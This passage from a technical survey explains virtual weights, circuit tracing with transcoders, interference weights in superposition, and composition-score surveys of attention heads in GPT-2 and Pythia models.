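$$x_i^T\, W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^T\, x_j,$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation of the head's internal space that depends on the distance between the two positions. K-composition then has the virtual weight $W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^T W_{OV}$, which differs from one distance to the next. Suppose a query and key both lie along $(1, 0)$, and the rotation is 0.1 radians per token. Their score is 1 at distance zero, about 0.54 at a distance of 10 tokens and almost −1 at 31.

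One can calculate the product for the distances that matter in a given circuit. The model applies the rotation after multiplying the stream by $W_K^T$, so the factor $W_K^T W_{OV}$, which gives the writer's contribution to the unrotated key, is the same at every distance. The key subspace also stays the same, and rotation preserves the length of the contribution. Distance changes how well the key matches a particular query. V-composition and the connections between MLPs contain no queries or keys, so rotation doesn't affect their virtual weights.

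### Learned features as readers and writers

Heads and neurons often take part in many unrelated behaviours, which makes a large virtual weight between two of them hard to interpret. Researchers can instead calculate virtual weights between learned features, such as the units of a transcoder. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using many units of which only a few are active at a time. Like a neuron, each unit reads from the residual stream along one vector, its encoder, and writes to it along another, its decoder. The virtual weight between two features in different layers is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder and the later feature's encoder.

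*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that, for a given input, transcoders and the heads' OV matrices form a strictly linear graph. The transcoder replaces the whole nonlinear MLP, so the MLP needs no linear approximation, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to find the connections.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied a version of this approach to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the company where they work. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. If feature $s$ reads at layer $\ell_s$ and feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, their virtual weight is

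$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} w_{\text{dec}}^{\,s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot w_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}.$$

The sum includes only what $s$ has written by the time $t$ reads. For example, if $s$ reads at layer 2 and $t$ at layer 4, the sum includes the decoders for layers 2 and 3 but not the one for layer 4, because that write happens after $t$ reads.

This weight covers only the path along the stream at a single position. A feature can also affect another through heads, which carry what it writes to other positions, or through other features in between. For each input, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales and draw a graph of the direct connections between features. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation times the sum of the weights of all paths through the stream and the heads. To compute a path's weight, they multiply the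 source's decoder vector by the OV matrix and attention weight of each head along the path, then take the dot product with the target's encoder vector. If the graph also includes the token embeddings and the transcoder's errors, the input to a feature's nonlinear function is exactly the sum of its incoming connections.

The part along the stream has the same weight on every input, but the weight of the part through heads depends on where the heads attend. Like virtual weights between neurons, those between features are therefore fixed numbers only when the features are at the same position. Sorting them by size is also unreliable, because features that are never active together may have large virtual weights.

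Virtual weights can be informative in a narrow domain such as addition. Ameisen and colleagues selected the features that were active on problems with numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most connections between them made sense. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feed features for a sum ending in 5, as do features for "a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8". Another group of features tracks the approximate size of the sum. To test this on "36 + 59", they set groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku to the negative of their usual activation. Doing this to the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, which changed the last digit but not the tens digit.

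The features for pairs of final digits exist because of a limit on what virtual weights can do in one step. A feature adds its inputs before it applies the nonlinear function. If $f(a, b)$ is the total it receives for the problem $a + b$, with one part from each number, then

$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should respond to both $1 + 4$ and $2 + 3$, so its total input must be above its threshold in each case. Virtual weights add a separate contribution from each number, so these two totals add up to the same amount as the totals for $1 + 3$ and $2 + 4$. At least one of those must then also be above the threshold, and the feature would respond to it too. No choice of virtual weights avoids this, so the model needs intermediate features.

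### What counts as direct depends on the features

Heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, but features come from training a separate transcoder, so their connections are only as good as that transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, which has 10 million features. On text where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence, the two models agreed on the most likely token half of the time. The graphs avoid this gap by adding the transcoder's errors back in, but no one can interpret those errors.

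Even a transcoder that reproduced the model's outputs perfectly might not reproduce its connections. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the direct connection is an artefact. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it in a small model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps, which the usual penalty for using many features could encourage. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

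Interventions on the original model partly support the connections. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graphs. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes to the stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers, so the predictions are least reliable for the most distant components.

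Training can also make the connections themselves sparse. The method in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* masks virtual weights so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

### Features inside the attention score

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph by Ameisen and colleagues shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction. Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't show why any head attended to the first "Sally", which is the important part of induction.

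Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by extending the expansion of the attention score from one writer to many features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the stream at each layer, which describe it as a sum of feature vectors $v_f$ with activations $a_f$, plus a constant and an error. Leaving out the constant and the error, the score is

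$$x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j \approx \sum_{f,\,g} a_f\, a_g\; v_f^T\, W_{QK}\, v_g,$$

where $f$ runs over the features at the query position and $g$ over those at the key position. With them, the equality is exact, apart from the complications of normalisation and rotary encoding. If 100 features are active at each position, the full expansion has $102 \cdot 102 = 10{,}404$ terms. Each is a single number for a pair of features, where K-composition between two heads gives a whole matrix.

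For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found two stages much like those in the small models, though the details differ. Some heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates features for "the last token was Aunt". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The first group attends to "Aunt" largely because features for a first name at the query match features for a title at the key. The second group attends to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the features for such names at "Sally", only inside the QK computation of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

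The intervention had to cover between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of the other heads were held fixed, probably because some later heads otherwise compensate. The connection that explains the behaviour is therefore between a pair of features and runs through many heads at once, so the expansion for any single head would have shown only part of it.

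A single head can also match several things independently. If the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" at the query match features for "the token after Mary" at the key, and features for an aunt's or uncle's name at the two positions match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, are weak, so the table of interactions has a rank of at least two. This cannot be inferred from a single composition score for the pair of heads.

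The sign of a connection can also vary between heads. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, "yellow" at the query and "banana" at the key raise the attention score in one set of heads and lower it in another. The first set leads to "Yes" and the second to "No". Replacing "yellow" with "red" reverses the signs. Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A description of a virtual weight between features therefore needs to specify which head provides it.

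To assign each connection to particular heads, they consider only features in adjacent layers, since the number of routes through several layers grows exponentially. If a head attends from position $i$ to position $j$, its share of the connection from feature $s$ at $j$ to feature $t$ at $i$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\; \big(v_t^T\, W_{OV}\, v_s\big)\, A_{ij}.$$

This again uses the OV matrix and the attention pattern, now with one feature on each side. But the features describe the stream and no longer replace the MLPs, so connections through an MLP are again linear approximations that may hold only near the input under study. The method also explains the attention scores but not the attention pattern. A head may attend to a position because its score is high or because all the others are low, and so far researchers have to look for the second case by hand.

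## Virtual weights that do no useful work

A large virtual weight can be useless if the two components it connects are never active together, or if the later component's response makes the predictions worse. Such weights are unavoidable in superposition, where a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions cannot then all be at right angles to each other, so components also read unrelated information that other components have written.

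### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional stream has to hold three features, A, B and C. Two unit vectors in a plane can be at right angles, but a third cannot be at right angles to both. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

$$v_A = (1, 0), \qquad v_B = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad v_C = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

If a later layer has one reader for each feature, pointing in that feature's direction, the virtual weights are the dot products

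$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the virtual weights on the diagonal are useful. When A alone is active with strength 1, its reader receives 1 and the other two receive −½ each. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes both errors. But when A and B are both active with strength 1, their readers receive only ½ each, so the arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active together.

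Pointing the readers in other directions cannot solve the problem. Suppose there are $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, and each reader picks up its own feature with strength 1. The matrix of virtual weights then has $n$ ones on its diagonal but a rank of at most $d$, which forces its squared entries to add up to at least $n^2/d$. The average squared weight between different features is therefore at least

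$$\frac{n - d}{d\,(n - 1)}.$$

For three features in two dimensions this is ¼, the square of the ½ above. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the typical unwanted weight (the root mean square) is at least 0.06, and every reader has 4,095 of them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a larger example: the unembedding of Llama 3 8B computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If every token had its own feature, the minimum would be only about 0.015, but there would be some 16 billion such weights.

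### From overlapping features to overlapping weights

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) includes a note by Chris Olah on what superposition does to the connections between features. Let $W^*_{ij}$ be the weight that an ideal, uncompressed model would have from feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later one. If these features have directions $u_i$ and $t_j$ in the real model, its matrix is roughly

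$$W \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, t_j u_i^T.$$

The virtual weight from some other feature $k$ to a feature $l$ is then

$$t_l^T W u_k \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(t_l \cdot t_j)(u_i \cdot u_k),$$

so every ideal weight leaks into every other one in proportion to the product of two overlaps. If two source features overlap by 0.5 and two target features by 0.4, an intended weight of 10 from the first source to the first target adds 2 to the weight from the second source to the second target. Olah named this weight superposition.

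Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these unwanted weights in networks so small that the intended connections are known. The simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each feature should connect only to itself, so 9,900 of the 10,000 virtual weights should ideally be zero. When they trained the network twice from different random starting points, the intended weights were clearly positive both times, but the remaining weights were unrelated between the two runs.

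In that network, the intended weights stand out from the unintended ones. The two overlap much more in a language model, so Olah and colleagues built a second network, which computes 128 outputs from 128 input features through 16 dimensions. Its intended and unintended weights overlap in size, so a size cut-off would remove some intended weights and keep some unintended ones. They had to search for settings that produced this overlap, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

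Their note offers two definitions of an interference weight. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Only the second can be applied directly to a trained language model, because nobody knows the model's ideal weights.

Summing the ideal weights may also be too simple. Olah and colleagues describe two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension and must both be doubled. Adding the ideal weights as in the formula above gives $2 + 2 = 4$, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features. They ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims.

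Arora, Acharya and colleagues at Stanford (2026) later reproduced the second network in *Matryoshka attribution*, but had to freeze the matrix that compresses the features to get the same behaviour reliably. They then trained a ranking of all 16,384 virtual weights by how much the network depends on them, accounting for how removing several together can have a different effect from removing each alone. The network had a lower loss with only the highest-ranked weights than with all of them. Some of its interference weights were therefore harmful, and a method with access to the data could find them.

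### Connections that no input uses

In a language model, one can at least check whether the two features joined by a virtual weight are ever active together. The team that traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for 1,000 features of its 18-layer research model, using about 150 million tokens. Many of the weights joined features that were never active together. Such weights were most common among the smallest, but they also made up a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the published analysis concerns the smaller 18-layer model.

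An unused weight may still have a function. The sample may have missed the rare inputs that use it, or a strongly negative weight may be keeping its target inactive. But large negative weights can also arise without having this function. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features that never occur together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. These weights are harmless because the target feature should be inactive whenever the source feature is active.

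The circuit-tracing team's remedy was to rescale each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from feature $i$ to feature $j$, by how much the two are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Suppose features are always either off or active with strength 1. A weight of 10 whose source is active for one in 10,000 of the target's activations scores 0.001. A weight of 0.1 whose source is active for half of them scores 0.05, fifty times as much. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a similar correction for the directions in a sparse autoencoder, multiplying the overlap of two directions by how often and how strongly they are active together.

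For a feature in a research model that promotes the names of games, this rescaling moved unrelated concepts down the list and left more connections that made sense. It also gave high scores to many extremely small weights, so the new order depended heavily on the activation statistics and less on the weights. The rescaling fails for inhibition, because a weight that always keeps its target inactive gets a score of zero.

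### Scoring the weights of a one-layer model

None of this showed that a particular virtual weight in a trained transformer was harmful. Turner and colleagues trained a model small enough to test this, using about 98 million tokens of text and code. It has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, four heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. They also replaced the MLP neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back in, so the expanded model computes exactly what the original does.

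Its inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which gives the following numbers of virtual weights.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to logit, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input at the query to input at the key | 104.9 million |

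That makes about 331 million virtual weights, all derived from 2.9 million parameters.

Turner and colleagues score these weights in two ways. **Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the vector of what the weight adds to each logit on some input, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

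where the variance is over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit has zero variance, and it indeed leaves all the probabilities as they were. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

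$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big].$$

The factor $p_j(1 - p_j)$ explains how a large weight can be ineffective. Suppose two weights come from the same token. The first is 4, but its target has a probability of only 0.0001 whenever that token occurs. The second is 1, but its target has a probability of 0.3, which makes the second weight about 130 times as effective.

**Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, which is the second definition from the toy model. It is negative for harmful weights. For a weight to a single logit $j$ it equals

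$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j = t}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the token that actually comes next and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is the penalty for taking probability away from other tokens, and the second is the reward when $j$ is correct.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The reward term is therefore always zero and the penalty always negative, so this weight can only increase the loss. If the model's virtual weights were free parameters, training would not favor this one. According to Turner and colleagues, nobody had previously used the effect on training loss to demonstrate such a weight in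 a trained transformer.

The weight does little damage because other paths lower the logit of "utions" so much that the weight's effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is a more common continuation. The other weights near the top also lead to capitalised continuations that fit the sound of a word.

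Size is sometimes a better guide to which weights are helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes their order. Another feature is for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down, but other harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

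A third feature, which responds strongly only to newlines, shows that even a weight in constant use may not help explain when a feature responds. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Looking at the weights alone could therefore give the false impression that the feature tracks position. The most effective weights are the negative ones from other whitespace tokens. They keep the feature from responding at those tokens, where the heads supply about as much input as at newlines.

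Harmful and helpful weights occur at every size across the whole model. To see how effectiveness relates to helpfulness, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights and estimated the helpfulness of each on a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle included both helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training puts strong pressure on harmful weights that have a large effect, but little on those whose effect hardly reaches the output.

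### How many weights are left

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model sparse enough to understand. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss was about 3.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms) before they removed any weights.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Increase in perplexity |
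|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 7% |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. Most virtual weights are dispensable, but the remaining 15 per cent still amount to about 50 million. Keeping only about 1 per cent, roughly as many as the model's original parameters, badly damaged the model.

A better way of ranking weights would probably not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects are tiny or statistically uncertain, but tens of per cent of the weights still qualify if only significant effects are counted. A more lenient criterion is to keep only enough weights to preserve 90 per cent of the sample's total helpfulness. That takes 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million in the full model, which is nearly three times the number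 of original parameters. Preserving 99 per cent takes 13.6 per cent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once may have a different effect.

Turner and colleagues suspect that this result comes from the choice of units. If any of 100 verbs can precede any of 100 nouns, connecting the words directly takes 10,000 weights. With one intermediate unit that all the verbs feed into and all the nouns read from, 200 weights are enough. The transcoder also has several features that respond to unrelated things, and the four heads probably do too. The result therefore doesn't rule out a sparse description of the same model in other units. This objection doesn't apply to the "utions" example, because it involves only tokens and logits.

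It is less clear how far the percentages apply to other models, because this one was tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped. The two scores are also hard to compute for large models. Even in this model, most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it can take a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps on average. Each weight outside the families that end at a logit also takes a lot of computation to score.

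### Reading circuits from weights alone

Size alone does not distinguish the weight from "IN" to "utions" from the Chinese feature's weight to the Chinese full stop. Telling which one does useful work requires knowing how often the source is active, how plausible the target is at that point and what comes next in real text. The weights give the possible connections, and data is needed to select among them, as when the circuit-tracing team considered only features active on addition problems. Claims about a pattern across a whole matrix, such as the positive eigenvalues of induction heads, should be less vulnerable to interference than claims about single weights, at least if the interference is as unsystematic as in the first toy model.

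A nonzero weight between two different features is sometimes useful. *Circuits Updates* suggested that overlapping weights can reinforce one another, but that overlap between features seemed always to be harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds an exception when features are correlated. If features A and B usually occur together and their directions have a positive dot product, writing B strengthens the reading of A when A is likely to be present. This helps on new text only if the same correlations hold.

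Helpfulness likewise depends on the text used to measure it, and a weight that is harmless on ordinary text may matter on other text. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can construct inputs that activate combinations of features that never occur naturally. Removing interference weights makes a model's usual behaviour easier to explain, but could therefore hide the causes of its failures under attack. Olah and colleagues think research on alignment, which asks whether a model's goals are the intended ones, can probably ignore these weights for the most part, but they are not fully convinced.

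## Surveys of all writer and reader pairs in a model

A survey scores every writer against every later reader, without starting from a known circuit. It can show how common strong connections are and which pairs have unusually high scores, although any single high score may still be due to interference. Wang's survey is the most complete so far. It covers seven models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, and GPT-Neo-125M. It gives a composition score to every connection among heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding, for a total of 633 million scores in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B.

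The low rank of attention heads makes this affordable. The K-composition score needs the norm of a product of two $d$ by $d$ matrices, but

$$\|W_{QK}W_{OV}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(X^T\,(W_Q^TW_Q)\,X\,(W_V^TW_V)\big), \qquad X = W_K^TW_O,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the reader and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the writer. Every matrix in the trace is only $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$. In Pythia-6.9B this cuts the work per pair by a factor of about 1,000, and one consumer graphics card completes the survey in 11 minutes.

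### Two baselines

To allow for chance overlap between heads, Wang uses two baselines, and they lead to very different numbers of connections.

The first baseline is random rotation. It keeps the singular values of both components and turns one component's subspace in a random direction. The squared composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the reader's input directions and the writer's output directions. A random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so the average squared score is also $1/d$, whatever the weights. For GPT-2 small this corresponds to a score of about 0.036. The spread around the average does depend on the singular values:

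$$\mathrm{Var}(C^2) = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_l q_l^2 - \frac1d\Big),$$

where $C$ is the score, and $p_k$ and $q_l$ are the shares of the reader's and the writer's total squared strength in each of their directions.

This spread is small. If both heads use 64 directions equally, the standard deviation is only 2 per cent of the average, so a squared score 5 per cent above average is more than two standard deviations above chance. In one of Wang's examples, the connection from head 4.7 (head 7 in layer 4, counting both from zero) to head 8.10 lies 15.7 standard deviations above chance. Complete orthogonality would lie 36 below, so the squared score is only about 1.4 times the chance level. A large deviation is therefore good evidence that training has oriented two heads relative to each other, but the connection may still be weak.

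The second baseline is the median score of trained connections of the same kind that span the same number of layers. Each connection's distance from that median is divided by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot inflate. Suppose K-composition scores between heads three layers apart have a median of 0.040 and a spread of 0.004. If the relative spread under rotation is the same as in the example above, a score of 0.040 is about eight standard deviations above the random-rotation baseline, but it is equal to the second baseline. A pair would need a score of 0.052 to be three spreads above the median.

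In GPT-2 small, 47 per cent of the 28,512 possible connections between heads score at least two standard deviations above a random-rotation baseline. Only 1,051 of the 28,512, or 3.7 per cent, stand out when compared with the typical trained pair, using a cut-off that should keep false discoveries to at most 5 per cent.

Neither figure is a count of the channels that the model uses. Trained weights can easily exceed a baseline set by random rotation. The second baseline relies on most pairs having no special connection, so it would hide a signal that most pairs share. Nearly every head reads from the embedding, so Wang does not use this baseline there. The selection also depends on the choice of statistics, since replacing the median and the robust spread with the mean and the ordinary standard deviation would remove 61 per cent of the selected connections.

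### Heads that overlap more or less than chance

Most pairs of heads are far above or far below the random rotation baseline. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above it and the percentage at least two below.

| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
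| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, between 70 and 89 per cent of each model's pairs fall outside the two-standard-deviation range. In a randomly initialised model, only 2 to 3 per cent fall on each side of it. Wang calls the pairs above the range super-coupled and those below it avoidant. In an avoidant pair, the write and read subspaces are closer to orthogonal than random ones would be.

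V-composition is mostly avoidant in all seven models, for unknown reasons. This fits the small contribution that virtual heads made in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. In K- and Q-composition, coupling is more common than avoidance, but the balance varies from nearly even in GPT-Neo's K-composition to 84 per cent coupling and 4 per cent avoidance in Pythia-6.9B.

The pattern also depends on depth. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to couple to heads in the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to avoid one another. Heads in layer 0 mostly avoid those in layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly to those in layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding. The position embedding couples to heads in layers 1 and 2, and almost all other heads avoid it.

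Connections that pass the stricter test are more common between distant layers, joining about 6 per cent of head pairs in adjacent layers and about 12 per cent of pairs eleven layers apart. The test compares each pair only with others at the same distance, so the increase means that a larger share of distant pairs stand out from others at the same distance, not that distant heads overlap more on average.

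### Neurons

For two neurons, the composition score is the absolute cosine between one neuron's output vector and the other's input vector. Random directions in 768 dimensions are already almost orthogonal, so the score cannot detect avoidance. Even an exactly orthogonal pair has a squared score only 0.7 standard deviations below the average.

Most of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small look like pairs of random directions. Chance would produce about 14 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, but the model has 140,927. The cosine is at least 0.5 in 2,066 pairs, which Wang calls wires. Chance would essentially never produce a cosine that large, and the largest is 0.89. Pythia-6.9B has more than 200 times as many pairs but only 1,837 wires.

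The wires in GPT-2 small are in use on ordinary text, where the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. By contrast, many large virtual weights in the 18-layer research model connect features that were never active together. Correlation doesn't show that the first neuron affects the second, since both may respond to the same input. Absolute cosines also omit the sign, so a wire may either activate or suppress the second neuron.

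### How the overlaps develop during training

Wang repeated the survey at different points in training, using the published checkpoints of the Pythia models. Pythia-160m starts at chance. After 1,000 training steps, 61 per cent of its K-composition pairs and 73 per cent of its Q-composition pairs are above the two-standard-deviation range, and none are below it. Avoidance in K-composition reaches 17 per cent of pairs by step 4,000 and 27 per cent by the end of training at step 143,000. Avoidance in V-composition starts slightly earlier, with 7 per cent of pairs at step 1,000, and grows to 45 per cent by step 4,000 and 63 per cent by the end.

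Pythia-2.8B shows the same order. At step 1,000, 56 per cent of its V-composition pairs are coupled and none are avoidant. By the end of training, 27 per cent are coupled and 50 per cent are avoidant. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) had earlier reported a similar decline in a single circuit of a two-layer model, where the induction heads' K-composition scores with some first-layer heads fell in later stages of training.

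The early coupling is too widespread to consist of separate channels between particular heads. In Pythia-2.8B at step 1,000, it includes 84 per cent of Q-composition pairs. A few strong directions that most heads write to and read from would produce coupling this widespread. Heads might then separate as they specialise, but the survey doesn't test this explanation.

### Removing a group of heads

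If the selected connections are meaningful, heads with many connections among themselves should work together. Wang linked any two heads of GPT-2 small that share at least one selected connection, then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into groups with many internal links. This produced five groups of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. One group, with 30 heads, contains all five induction heads and two of the three name-movers. Those seven heads stayed together in all ten runs with different random seeds.

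To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The average loss was 12.61 nats on the first 128 tokens and 0.21 on the copy. The difference of 12.40 nats measures how well the model copies from its context. Wang then removed heads by replacing each one's output with a constant based on its average over the prompts. The control figures are medians for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

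| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Copying lost with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Whole group except induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing head 4.11 and the 24 other heads separately does little damage, but removing them together eliminates 72.9 per cent of copying. They must partly compensate for each other, so testing single heads would have missed most of their importance. The 24 alone are not clearly special, since removing one of their random control sets reduced copying by 36.1 per cent. Removing the whole group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the group does more than copy random tokens.

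The result holds up well in GPT-2 medium. Removing its five strongest induction heads costs only 4.7 per cent of copying, whereas removing the 47-head group costs 93.4 per cent and random sets cost 2.0 per cent. In the other models, the controls are less clean:

- **GPT-2 large:** the group contains a quarter of all heads, and random sets of the same size already destroy 20 to 24 per cent of copying.
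- **Pythia-160m:** the group of 25 destroys 86.2 per cent, but it contains only three of the five induction heads. Random sets matched by layer destroy 27.4 per cent.
- **Pythia-2.8B:** the group has 443 of 1,024 heads and destroys 97.1 per cent, against 2.9 per cent for an equal number of heads from outside it. No separate control with the same number of heads per layer is possible, because the group fills more than half of many layers.
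- **GPT-Neo-125M:** random sets destroy between 64 and 97 per cent, so the test says nothing about the group.

A similar test on neurons gave a smaller effect. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they couple to the five induction heads. Removing the top 1,000 (2.7 per cent of all neurons) reduced copying by 19.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random neurons. Removing the top 100 reduced it by less than 1 per cent. Neurons therefore support induction only as a large group, at least in this model.

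Wang chose the 30-head group because it contained the induction heads, so its function was known in advance. The functions of the other four groups are untested.

### A wiring diagram that ignores strength

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, surveyed the heads of GPT-2 small with a different score, the projection kernel. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces, and does not depend on how strongly a head uses each direction. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any in the other. The next is the smallest among directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. For two of these heads, the score ranges from 0 to 64. Random subspaces score about 5.3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11,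 or 2 per cent of the mean. The percentage is the same for composition scores with equal singular values.

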